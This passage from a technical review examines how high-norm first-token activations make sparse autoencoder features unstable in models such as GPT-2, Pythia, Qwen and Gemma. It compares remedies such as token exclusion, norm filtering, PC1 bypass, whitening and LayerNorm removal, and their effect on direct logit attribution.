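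By this measure, the top 50 features still recurred clearly less often than the comparison group only in Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. The GPT-2 model evidently depends on the presence of its tiles, but much less on their small variations from text to text.

### What a penalty on activation size changes

In the two-feature example, the activations add up to 15,000, whereas a single feature along PC1 needs only 3,000. The same holds for any number of features. If the features have length one and their activations z_j are not negative, then

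‖x‖ = Σ z_j cos(d_j, x) ≤ Σ z_j

The two sides are equal only if every active feature points exactly along x. Reconstructing PC1 with the single aligned feature therefore gives the smallest L1 penalty, β Σ z_j, when that term is added to the training loss.

Delisle and Tan added this penalty to their GPT-2 SAEs. Raising β from 0 to 0.03, then 0.1, then 0.3 increased the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6.4 to 14.8, then 52.1, then 94.9 per cent. The average number of active features fell only from 64 to 63.5, and content FVU stayed at 0.139.

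But the number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300, so the SAEs didn't settle on a single aligned feature. Partly aligned features still made up 73 per cent of the top 50, but 72 per cent of them now recurred, up from 3 per cent. The average cosine between matched top features from two runs, ignoring PC1, rose from 0.17 to 0.83. The penalty seems to have selected one of many equally accurate reconstructions, for the content as well as for PC1.

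The inversion also depends on the type of SAE. BatchTopK, which fixes the total number of active features across a batch of tokens, also produced it, as did a version of JumpReLU, in which each feature has its own threshold. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty did not, and 95 to 100 per cent of their top 50 features recurred in each of the eight models tested.

Gated SAEs give the clearest evidence that activation size is what matters. They use separate parameters to determine which features fire and how strongly, and their usual penalty gives no gradient to the parameters that only set the strength. With that penalty, 11 per cent of the top 50 recurred in GPT-2. The figure rose to 89 per cent when a penalty on activation size acted only on those strength parameters, but was 10 per cent when it acted only on the encoder weights used to determine both.

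The penalty needs careful tuning. In a separate GPT-2 experiment that also limited the size of gradients, β = 0.3 left the SAEs almost inactive, with an average of 0.05 active features per token. Replacing TopK can also reduce accuracy. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty explained 83.3 per cent of the variance on GPT-2 with 62 active features, while a TopK SAE explained 89.2 per cent with 64.

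Delisle and Tan also started training with one feature already pointing along PC1. The median number of tiles in GPT-2 fell from 65 to one, and 68 per cent of the top 50 recurred. But content FVU rose from 0.149 to 0.165, and about a quarter fewer features remained in use. TopK training can thus reach a solution with almost no tiles, but the rest of the reconstruction becomes somewhat less accurate.

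### The first-position feature in GPT-2

Some features that rebuild the large component do recur. One is the first-position feature from the previous section, which Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. In layer 8, it was always the third most frequently active feature across SAEs of different sizes and training settings, firing on about 30 per cent of tokens. The two more frequent features also tracked position. One fired more strongly later in the text, and the other more strongly earlier but not at the first position.

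An SAE can show this regularity and still contain unstable tiles. In Delisle and Tan's ten-seed GPT-2 experiment, the typical SAE had one feature closely aligned with PC1 alongside its 65 tiles. Across their ten models, five dictionaries had no feature with a squared cosine with PC1 of 0.6 or more, but where such features existed, they recurred in every run. The first-position feature is probably one of these recurring features. Searching for the most frequently active features would miss most of the tiles, since only about three PC1-aligned features are active at an ordinary GPT-2 token.

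Gao and colleagues found that the first-position feature was always paired with another feature pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. They suspected a training failure in which the second feature cancels unwanted activity in the first. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. It reports such pairs among the frequently active features of several kinds of SAE, in both GPT-2 and Gemma 2, and argues that they reconstruct specific directions in the residual stream. The number of frequently active features levelled off within about 100,000 training steps.

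Opposite pairs of features also let an SAE represent deviations on both sides of the mean, which a single feature can't do because its activation can't be negative. Along PC1, first tokens lie far to one side of the mean and ordinary tokens slightly to the other.

### Features that respond to vector length

Vector length can affect far more of the dictionary than the tiles do. Before adding a bias, an SAE's encoder scores each feature by a dot product:

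w_i · x = ‖w_i‖ · ‖x‖ · cos(w_i, x)

A longer activation x therefore gets a higher score on every feature it is slightly aligned with. But normalisation removes most of this length before the next layer uses the vector. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) tested how much the model relies on length by swapping either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths, measured by KL divergence.

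They then trained an encoder that could choose how much to use length:

score_i = e^b · ‖x‖^a · cos(w_i, x) + bias_i

This is a dot product when a = 1, and only the direction matters when a = 0. On layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the learned value of a was about 0.26. When each feature had its own exponent, none exceeded 0.5. The standard and cosine SAEs each had 65,536 features, with about 80 active per token, and both explained 77 per cent of the variance.

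Only 8,661 of the standard SAE's features had a close counterpart in the cosine SAE. The other 55,789 had 86 per cent of their activity on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors.

Naihin and Stambler also tested both SAEs with sparse probing, which measures how well the single best feature can classify texts. Across eight tasks, average accuracy was 66.7 per cent for the standard SAE and 81.3 per cent for the cosine SAE with separate exponents. In one representative run, the gap shrank from 14.9 to 2.0 percentage points when both SAEs could use only features that both had learned, so most of the advantage came from features that the standard SAE had not learned.

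A feature can fire more on long vectors and still carry meaning, so the 55,789 features may not all detect only length. Language-model judges found about a fifth of the features interpretable in both SAEs.

The method of selecting features also matters. With ordinary TopK, the length of a token's activation vector multiplies all of its scores equally, so apart from the effect of biases, it doesn't change which features are selected. But Naihin and Stambler mainly used BatchTopK, which selects the highest scores across a batch, so a long vector can leave fewer active features for shorter ones. If one token in 1,000 were long enough to activate 20,000 features, it would use a quarter of the budget. A few tokens with massive activations could therefore produce much of the pattern. The choice of encoder still made a difference with ordinary TopK, where the cosine encoder's advantage was 5 to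 7 points.

The advantage was only 3.4 points in Gemma-2-2B, and it disappeared in the deep layers of models that use LayerNorm. The standard SAE was 3.5 points better at classifying sentiment in Qwen3-8B, perhaps because length carries useful information for that task.

### Instability beyond PC1

Massive activations explain why the top of the ranking is unstable, but most of the features that fail to recur have little to do with PC1. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on activations without PC1, a remedy the next section examines, between 44 and 68 per cent of all features recurred, depending on the model. The share rose substantially only in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 47.8 to 61.4 per cent, and in GPT-2 it fell slightly, from 46.6 to 44.3 per cent.

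Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation extends the two-feature example. If several true features lie in a space with fewer dimensions than features, an SAE can find the space without finding the individual features. They tested this on 32-dimensional artificial data made from 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

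The 96 SAEs for GPT-2 showed a similar pattern. About 10 per cent of the features appeared in almost no other runs, but the spaces they spanned were much the same across runs.

Unlike Delisle and Tan, they found that unstable features matter little. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features fire less often, but removing the stable ones still did far more damage. The findings are compatible because one concerns features sampled from the whole dictionary and the other concerns only the top 50.

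The data may also have differed. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs explained 89 per cent of the variance, compared with 99.6 per cent in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiments, which suggests that first tokens had much less weight in Gerasimov's data. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share levelled off at about 8 per cent by 10 billion tokens.

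## Excluding, rescaling or bypassing high-norm tokens

High-norm tokens cause only part of the trouble with SAEs, but researchers can address that part, and most teams that publish SAEs already do. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models on every token except BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs and transcoders on Llama-3.1-8B, putting a BOS token in front of every document but excluding its activation from the training data. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) instead dropped activations with extremely large norms, which occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B and especially at the first token, but they don't give the cutoff.

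For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, Gao and colleagues subtracted the mean of each vector's coordinates, then scaled the vector to length one. Google's and Llama Scope's SAEs instead rescale activations by one fixed number for all tokens, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) kept this practice for the newer Gemma 3 models. A single factor lets researchers reuse the same training settings at layers whose activations differ greatly in size, but a vector 50 times as long as its neighbours stays 50 times as long.

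In chat models, the excluded part can be several tokens long. When Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2, they began every document with the same short prefix, which marks the start of the user's turn. They excluded the whole prefix because its tokens had much larger norms than the rest.

### Whether exclusion catches the high-norm tokens

If an exclusion rule works, PC1 should no longer dominate the variance among the remaining tokens. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1's share of the variance for several sets of tokens from texts of up to 128 tokens.

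| Model and input | All tokens | Without position 0 | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with BOS | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, with BOS | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, without BOS | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

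Dropping position 0 is enough in GPT-2, and in Llama when the text starts with BOS. It fails in Pythia and Qwen because other high-norm tokens occur later in the text. High-norm tokens make up 1.4 per cent of the data in GPT-2, or one per text of about 70 tokens, and 2.9 per cent in Pythia-1.4B, or two per text.

Even a few missed high-norm tokens can dominate the variance. A high-norm vector in Qwen-2.5-7B lies about 15,000 from the others along PC1, while an ordinary token's content has a length of about 65. If one such vector remained among 1,000 ordinary ones, PC1 would still account for 98 per cent of the variance.

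Removing the BOS token has opposite effects in Llama and Gemma. Without it, Llama has high-norm tokens at later positions as well as at position 0, so the rule that works with BOS fails. Similarly, in Mistral-7B, the first full stop develops massive activations only if no BOS token comes before it. Gemma without BOS has no dominant direction. Leaving out BOS still isn't a good remedy, because Barbero and colleagues found that a model that always had BOS in training can predict much worse without it.

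In Gemma's results with BOS, dropping special tokens helped but dropping position 0 barely did, probably because of padding. Delisle and Tan dropped the first slot of each padded array, but Gemma's tokenizer pads short texts on the left by default. In many texts, that slot would have held padding, with the BOS token further along. With a limit of 512 tokens, which few of the texts reach, dropping the first slot left PC1's share unchanged at 70.8 per cent. A mask by array index can therefore miss the BOS token.

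Excluding special tokens may also be insufficient in newer Gemma models. Delisle and Tan excluded them when testing the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, but the ratio of content FVU to total FVU was typically 2.1, which implies that PC1 still held about half of the remaining variance.

### Filtering by norm

A norm cutoff can remove long vectors at any position in the sequence. Delisle and Tan tried to reconstruct the unstated Qwen-Scope filter on Qwen3-8B with cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. At layers 7 and 18, all three gave identical results, so there must be a wide gap between ordinary and high-norm vectors. Each cutoff removed 0.8 per cent of the activations, about one per 128-token text, and PC1's share at layer 7 fell from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent. By layer 30, the long vectors had shrunk relative to the others, so the cutoff of 20 removed nothing and PC1 kept 75 per cent.

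The results for one of the layer-18 SAEs show how badly total FVU can mislead when an SAE meets tokens outside its training data.

| Tokens scored | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.225 | 20.8 |
| Without the 0.8% with the longest vectors | 0.329 | 0.337 |

Including the long vectors lowers the total FVU, even though the SAE fails on exactly those vectors. Over all tokens, the SAE's error outside PC1 is 21 times the variance outside PC1. At layer 7, even the total FVU was above 1.

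Splicing an SAE trained without high-norm tokens into the model at every position makes the model's predictions worse. The GPT-2 SAE described earlier gave a loss of 5.32 instead of 4.11. Delisle and Tan had filtered its training data at ten times the median norm. With the same cutoff, the loss rose by 0.73 nats in Gemma-2-2B, 0.36 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.31 in Pythia-1.4B.

Users can avoid this damage by leaving the excluded positions unspliced:

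x̂_t = SAE(x_t) if ‖x_t‖ is below the cutoff, and x̂_t = x_t otherwise

Later tokens then attend to the original first-token vector. The filtered SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B were slightly more accurate than the standard ones on ordinary tokens, so this rule should remove nearly all of the extra loss. Lieberum and colleagues took a different precaution and masked special tokens when they averaged their scores. Such an average excludes the prediction made at BOS but can still include the harm that a bad BOS reconstruction does to later predictions.

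The effect of leaving a position unspliced depends on the token there. A BOS token at position 0 has the same vector in every text, so copying that vector leaves nothing about the text unexplained. In GPT-2 or Qwen, position 0 usually holds an ordinary word, and the SAE then doesn't explain that word or the prediction that follows it.

### Bypassing PC1

Delisle and Tan's own remedy keeps every token and takes out one direction:

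1. Compute the mean activation μ and the unit vector v along PC1.
2. For each activation x, compute the coefficient c = v · (x − μ).
3. Train an SAE in the usual way to reconstruct the rest, r = x − μ − cv.
4. When splicing, give the model x̂ = μ + SAE(r) + cv.

The SAE never receives the large component, and the model gets it back almost exactly. No token needs special treatment, so the method also works when high-norm tokens occur at unpredictable positions.

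The table shows how often the 50 most important features recurred in another training run and how much bypass reduced two kinds of error. The "post-hoc" column gives results for a method that needs no retraining.

| Model | Recurring: standard | Recurring: post-hoc | Recurring: bypass | Fall in content FVU with bypass | Fall in loss added by splicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
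| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% | 1.9% | 10.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 1.2% | 4.7% |

Recurrence improves greatly wherever it was poor, but accuracy improves only modestly except in Qwen. Bypass also has a small unfair advantage, because it passes on c in addition to the 64 active features. With 63 features plus c, it kept 75 per cent of its improvement in content FVU in GPT-2 and 99 per cent in Qwen. GPT-2's improvement in loss may not be real, because a separate comparison with three seeds and a smaller test set found a loss of 4.114 both with and without bypass.

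Part of the improvement arises because the features no longer have to reconstruct the large component. At GPT-2's high-norm tokens, the bypass cut the mean squared error outside PC1 by 57 per cent. It cut this error by only 2 per cent at ordinary tokens, but these are so much more numerous that they account for 84 per cent of the total reduction.

Qwen's much larger gain may come from how training subtracts the mean. If 1.9 per cent of the tokens lie 15,000 away along PC1, the overall mean is about 285 away from a typical ordinary token. Subtracting that mean gives every ordinary token a constant offset more than four times as long as its content. A standard SAE has to reconstruct this offset, which would explain why about 27 PC1-aligned features are active at Qwen's ordinary tokens. Bypass removes the offset, but filtering doesn't unless one recomputes the mean afterwards. Qwen was also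 the only model where the filtered SAE did worse than the standard SAE on ordinary tokens, with a content FVU of 0.343 against 0.278.

Removing one direction is enough to make most of the top features recur. In Pythia-160M, 4 per cent of the top 50 features recurred with no components removed, 86 per cent with one removed, and between 74 and 90 per cent with 2 to 50 removed. Bypass does not help where PC1 is weak. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, for example, it slightly reduced recurrence, from 96 to 92 per cent.

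Bypass also helps crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct two sets of activations at once, for example from two layers. Delisle and Tan trained them on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B. Bypass raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 3–4 per cent to 83–93 per cent. Giving each set its own scale made no difference.

Recurring features are not necessarily more useful. In the description test from the previous section, the score of GPT-2's 100 most important features rose from 0.47 to 0.73 with bypass, but in Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 0.84 to 0.74. Llama's standard ranking includes features that fire almost only at BOS, which may score well because they are easy to describe. Bypass changed the average accuracy of classifying texts with the 20 most informative features by less than one percentage point in every model tested.

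An editing experiment gives better evidence that the new ranking is more useful. Delisle and Tan picked five of the top 50 features and copied their values from one sentence into another, for example from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject. An edit succeeded if it changed whether the model rated "is" or "are" more likely, and if copying values from a sentence where only another noun had changed did not.

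| Model | Standard | Post-hoc | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 34% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 17% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 30% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 77% | 75% |

The standard ranking fails completely in GPT-2 because almost none of its top 50 features relate to grammar. In Llama and Gemma, the standard ranking already included usable features. Pythia-6.9B was tested with only one seed, and its edits failed whichever ranking was used.

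With bypass, the SAE doesn't interpret c, a single number per token that is active everywhere and that the model depends on. This number seems to hold little information about the text. Across eight models, it explained at most 6 per cent of the variation in the uncertainty of next-token predictions. But it explained 32 per cent of the variation in Llama's loss per token, presumably because c marks the BOS token and the first word of a text is hard to guess.

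### Changing the ranking instead of the SAE

A researcher with an existing SAE can leave PC1-aligned features out of the importance ranking. Delisle and Tan excluded every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01, which removed between 0.7 and 3.9 per cent of the features in use. The remaining top features recur about as often as they do with bypass and are about as good for editing (see tables). The method takes almost no extra work, since it needs only the direction of PC1.

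In GPT-2, removing one of the new top-ranked features raised the loss by 0.013 nats on average, compared with 0.097 for one of the original top 50. Most of the 0.097 came from disrupted cancellation between tiles, so 0.013 is probably closer to what a single meaningful feature contributes.

Post-hoc selection doesn't improve the reconstruction, because the SAE still uses nearly all of its active features on PC1 at high-norm tokens. Post-hoc selection also discards the stable first-position feature along with the unstable tiles, so it would be a poor choice for anyone studying attention sinks.

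Leaving position 0 out of the loss used to rank features works nearly as well, and raised recurrence to 70 per cent in GPT-2. Leaving it out of training is less effective. When Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs only on later tokens but ranked their features at all positions, 40 per cent recurred.

### Scaling each vector, and whitening

With an SAE trained on vectors of length one, the user has to store each vector's original length and multiply it back in before splicing. *Whitening* rescales directions instead of tokens. It rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each coordinate by roughly its standard deviation:

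y_i = u_i · (x − μ) / √(λ_i + ε)

Here u_i is the i-th principal component, λ_i is the variance along it, and ε is a small constant that keeps the division stable. Delisle and Tan set ε to 0.0001 times the variance of PC1. They trained SAEs on activations transformed in these ways and reversed the transformation before scoring. Each SAE was allowed the same number of active coefficients, though length scaling also needs two extra numbers per token.

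| Treatment | GPT-2: content FVU | GPT-2: loss | Qwen-2.5-7B: content FVU | Qwen-2.5-7B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 4.114 | 0.323 | 2.505 |
| Bypass | 0.134 | 4.116 | 0.202 | 2.465 |
| Each vector scaled to length one | 0.138 | 4.129 | 0.474 | 2.656 |
| Whitening | 0.134 | 4.136 | 0.196 | 2.465 |

Scaling each vector gives slightly worse results in GPT-2 and clearly worse results in Qwen. It gives errors in long vectors almost no weight in training, but these errors return to full size when the user restores the original length. In GPT-2, combining scaling with bypass gave a higher content FVU and a higher loss than either method alone.

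Whitening matches bypass in Qwen because of the constant ε. All the components other than PC1 together have only about 0.0011 times PC1's variance, so at most 11 of them can have a variance above ε. For nearly all the others, ε dominates the square root, so whitening multiplies them by the same factor. PC1 ends up about 100 times smaller relative to the rest, which makes whitening close to a partial bypass in this model.

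Whitening, unlike bypass, enlarges errors along PC1 when it is undone. In Qwen, the whitened SAE's total FVU was 2.4 times that of the standard SAE, and judging by the reported scores, about three quarters of its remaining squared error lies along PC1. But its loss was as low as with bypass, so a researcher choosing between the whitened and standard SAEs by total FVU would have picked the standard one, which had the higher loss. In GPT-2, whitening lowered content FVU but raised the loss by 0.02 nats, and in Gemma-2-2B it changed very little. Delisle and Tan also cite earlier work in which whitening made reconstructions less faithful but helped classifiers that read SAE features.

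### Baselines for each token or position

Another approach gives the SAE a head start that depends on the token. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, observed that the activation at a token resembles what the model computes for that token with no context. They estimated that 35 to 45 per cent of the features in a widely used GPT-2 SAE mainly rebuild common single tokens. Their version adds a table L with one learned vector per vocabulary item:

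x̂_t = W_dec z + b + L[token_t]

The features then only have to represent what the context adds. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, these SAEs needed about 25 per cent fewer active features for the same accuracy. Across the later layers, they reached the final scores of ordinary SAEs 6 to 10 times faster. In layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, splicing in one of these SAEs raised the loss by 4.5 per cent, compared with 7.6 per cent for an ordinary SAE, though both were trained on only 70 million tokens.

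To fill the table before training, Dooms and Wilhelm ran the pair BOS, t through the model for each token t and took the activation at t. If t is run by itself, it is at position 0 and in many models acquires the large component that all first tokens share. Putting even an unrelated token in front of t gives a vector much closer to t's usual activations than running t alone does, so keeping t out of the first position matters most.

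The same problem limits the table at position 0. Each token has one entry wherever it appears, so the entry for "The" can't include a large component that "The" has only at the start of a text. But if every text starts with BOS, the entry for BOS can store its entire vector, since that vector never changes. Such a table could therefore be an almost exact bypass for Llama-3.1-8B with BOS, but not for GPT-2 or Qwen without BOS.

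One could also store a baseline for each position. The average PC1 coordinate at each position was good enough in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but when Delisle and Tan used it in other models, the loss rose from 2.58 to 4.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 2.97 to 3.27 in Pythia-6.9B. In those two models, the later high-norm tokens occur at different positions in different texts, so a fixed value per position can't account for them. Bypass can handle these tokens because it computes c from each activation.

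### Models that keep long vectors out of the data

These remedies all work around vectors that the model has already produced. In vision models, high-norm vectors can instead be moved to extra tokens called *registers*. A vision transformer treats each patch of an image as a token, and some background patches become high-norm tokens. Registers correspond to no part of the image, so the model can store high-norm vectors there. Researchers can train a model with registers from the start, or they can add one to a trained model and move the activations of the MLP neurons that produce high-norm vectors to that register.

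Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the patch activations of DINOv2-base with and without registers, leaving the registers themselves out.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Longest vector relative to median | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 57 | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Standard, with PC1 bypass | 96.2% | 57 | 0.013 | 0.333 |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 1.7 | 0.428 | 0.441 |
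| Register added later, 2 neurons redirected | 75.7% | 19 | 0.085 | 0.349 |
| Register added later, 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 2.3 | 0.415 | 0.429 |

Registers nearly close the gap between total and content FVU, so total FVU becomes a reliable measure. But they do not make the patches easier to reconstruct. Content FVU was higher with registers, though the comparison is loose because the content itself may differ. The features did not become more stable either. Across the whole dictionary, 29 per cent recurred between runs in the standard model and 16 per cent in the model trained with registers, although the typical best match was somewhat closer with registers.

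The equivalent test for language models would compare SAEs on two models that differ only in whether their attention has a gate of the kind that prevents sinks. *Qwen-Scope* comes closest. Four of its seven models belong to the Qwen3.5 series, whose ordinary attention layers include an output gate, and the other three are ungated Qwen3 models. It reports that extreme activations were most common in two of the ungated models, as one would expect if gates prevent such activations. But it gives no numbers, and it doesn't list the third ungated model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, among those most affected.

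## Linear approximations of normalisation and circuits

A circuit is a set of model components, such as attention heads or features, that together produce a particular behaviour. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers want to trace a prediction back to each layer's contribution. Normalisation makes this harder because its divisor r(x) depends on the whole vector. If one head writes a longer vector, normalisation shrinks every other contribution.

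Many researchers therefore *freeze* normalisation by replacing r(x) with a constant. This makes the step linear, so they can study each contribution separately. How well freezing works at the first position depends mainly on where the constant comes from.

### A shared divisor or a separate one

The simplest way to make normalisation linear is to use one average divisor for all tokens. Suppose ordinary vectors have length 100, the average divisor scales them correctly, and the first token's vector has length 3,000. Real normalisation gives both a length of √d. The approximation gives the first token's vector a length of 30√d, so every linear layer that receives it produces an output 30 times too large.

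In the attention head worked through earlier, the first token had a score of 8 and a value of length 0.04. With the shared divisor, the score becomes 240 and the value's length becomes 1.2. The first token then receives almost all the attention, even when another token matches the query with a score of 12, so the head can no longer fetch information from other tokens. When the head is idle, its output is at least 12 times as long as it should be.

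Including the first token in the average doesn't solve this. In a 64-token text, it raises the average divisor by 45 per cent. The first token's normalised vector is still about 21 times too long, and the ordinary ones are 31 per cent too short. In a 1,024-token text, the ordinary vectors are only 3 per cent too short, but the first is 29 times too long.

The alternative is to run the model on a prompt, store the divisor at each position and layer, and reuse those values. This reproduces the original run exactly. Errors appear only when the researcher changes an activation and keeps its old divisor.

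| Case | First token (length 3,000) | Ordinary token (length 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared divisor, nothing changed | 30 times too long | correct |
| Own divisor, nothing changed | correct | correct |
| Own divisor, vector of length 100 added at right angles | 0.06% too long | 41% too long |
| Own divisor, vector halved | half the correct length | half the correct length |
| Own divisor, large component removed to leave length 100 | 30 times too short | – |

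When the approximation uses the first token's own divisor, ordinary-sized changes are therefore safer to make at that token, but it is a bad place to study the large component itself.

A shared approximation is also less risky before the large component appears. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates LayerNorm to split the keys of GPT-2 small's first-layer heads into position and content parts. These heads act before the first MLP, where GPT-2's outlier coordinates begin.

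### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Researchers can also change the model so that a constant divisor is exact. Stefan Heimersheim did this with GPT-2 small in 2024, and *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL.

Heimersheim replaced the divisor in one normalisation step with a constant, then trained the model until its loss recovered before moving on to the next. Each replacement raised the loss from about 3.0 to 3.5, and sometimes to 5.0. The loss usually fell back to between 3.0 and 3.1 within 100 training iterations. Changing too much at once could make the loss jump to about 8 and never recover.

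The first position needed its own constant, so Heimersheim used one average divisor for position 0 and another for all later positions. Removing the normalisation before the value vectors was harder, and worked only after Heimersheim also gave the position-0 constant to end-of-text tokens, which have long vectors too. Heimersheim wondered whether that constant suited these tokens or whether any larger number would have worked. The finished model uses one constant for every position, and the first token's vector is no longer unusually long.

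Baroni and colleagues used a single constant for all positions from the start, averaged over all tokens in a batch. To keep training stable, they added an auxiliary loss that penalises differences in vector size:

L_aux = λ · E[(σ_t − σ̂)²]

Here σ_t is the standard deviation of the coordinates of token t's vector just before the final normalisation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The target σ̂ is the average of σ_t over all tokens except the token at position 0 and end-of-text tokens, which are excluded because their σ_t is consistently larger in GPT-2.

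The first token is left out when the target is calculated but still counts towards the penalty. If its σ_t is ten times the target, and the other 1,023 tokens in a text each miss the target by 10 per cent, it accounts for 89 per cent of the penalty. The auxiliary loss therefore pushes the first token's σ_t towards that of the other tokens. An early version of the method without this loss worked for GPT-2 small but not for the larger models.

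The table gives cross-entropy on OpenWebText (the training data) and on a filtered version of The Pile. As a control, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned each model for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place.

| Model | OpenWebText: original | OpenWebText: fine-tuned control | OpenWebText: no LayerNorm | Filtered Pile: original | Filtered Pile: no LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.876 |
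| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.399 |

The control is the fairer comparison on OpenWebText, since fine-tuning alone lowers the loss there. Removing LayerNorm raises the loss by 0.01 to 0.07 nats relative to the control, and longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap.

The filter matters a great deal for GPT-2 XL. It removes texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as certain control characters. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original, but the median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. A tiny share of extreme cases must therefore account for nearly all of the increase in the average. Baroni and colleagues attribute it to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences. This can happen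 because dividing by a constant doesn't limit the length of the final vector, and a longer final vector gives more extreme predictions.

### The first position without LayerNorm

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium also removed most of the extra length of the first token's vector. Baroni and colleagues measured vector lengths on 1,000 texts of up to 512 tokens. In the versions with LayerNorm, the first token's vector grew from about 500 to 3,600, close to ten times the length of other tokens' vectors. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500 in every layer.

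They trace the largest jump to attention in layer 3. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the largest outlier coordinate grew most in an MLP. The two sizes of GPT-2 may build up the large component differently.

The auxiliary loss can't fully explain the shorter vectors, because they also became shorter in experiments without it. With a constant divisor, a vector that is ten times too long is still ten times too long when it enters the next layer, so there is good reason to expect fine-tuning to shrink it.

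The first token's peak vector length fell by more than 85 per cent, but attention sinks mostly remained. The share of heads in which the first token attracted at least 30 per cent of the attention fell by less than a fifth, from 55.3 to 45.3 per cent. Baroni and colleagues' heading for these results, "First position tokens are no longer special", is true of vector length but not of attention.

These models are poor substitutes for ordinary GPT-2 in research on the first position, because fine-tuning changes the behaviour being studied. Removing LayerNorm has other effects too, such as making GPT-2 Medium overconfident. The gap between its predicted probabilities and its accuracy grew from about 0.019 to 0.034, and the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53.

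### Direct logit attribution

The models without LayerNorm give researchers a way to measure how much error freezing causes in the ordinary ones. Direct logit attribution estimates how much one component adds to the logits, the scores that the model turns into next-token probabilities. Let h be the final residual-stream vector, c the component's contribution to it, and W_U the matrix that produces the logits. The component's true direct effect is the change in the logits when one subtracts c and normalises again:

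direct effect = (Norm(h) − Norm(h − c)) W_U

Direct logit attribution instead keeps the divisor from the original run:

estimate = (c / r(h)) W_U

Leaving out LayerNorm's learned scale and the subtraction of the mean, the difference between the two is

direct effect − estimate = (h − c) · (1/r(h) − 1/r(h − c)) · W_U

The estimate is exact if removing c leaves the divisor unchanged. Otherwise, the new divisor rescales the rest of the vector, and the estimate leaves this out.

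Baroni and colleagues compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 texts of 512 tokens and the logit of the correct next token. They measured the error as the average absolute difference divided by the average absolute direct effect. It was 49.07 per cent in the original model, 57.85 per cent in the fine-tuned control and zero in the model without LayerNorm. The zero follows from the algebra, because that model's divisor is constant. The main finding is the 49 per cent error, which means that a standard method's estimate of a typical head's direct effect is off by about half.

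The 49 per cent figure is an average over positions, so it doesn't measure the error at the first one. Position 0 supplies only one of the 512 predictions in each text. For this position to account for even half of the error, its average absolute error would have to be about 125 times the average direct effect. Most of the error therefore probably comes from ordinary tokens.

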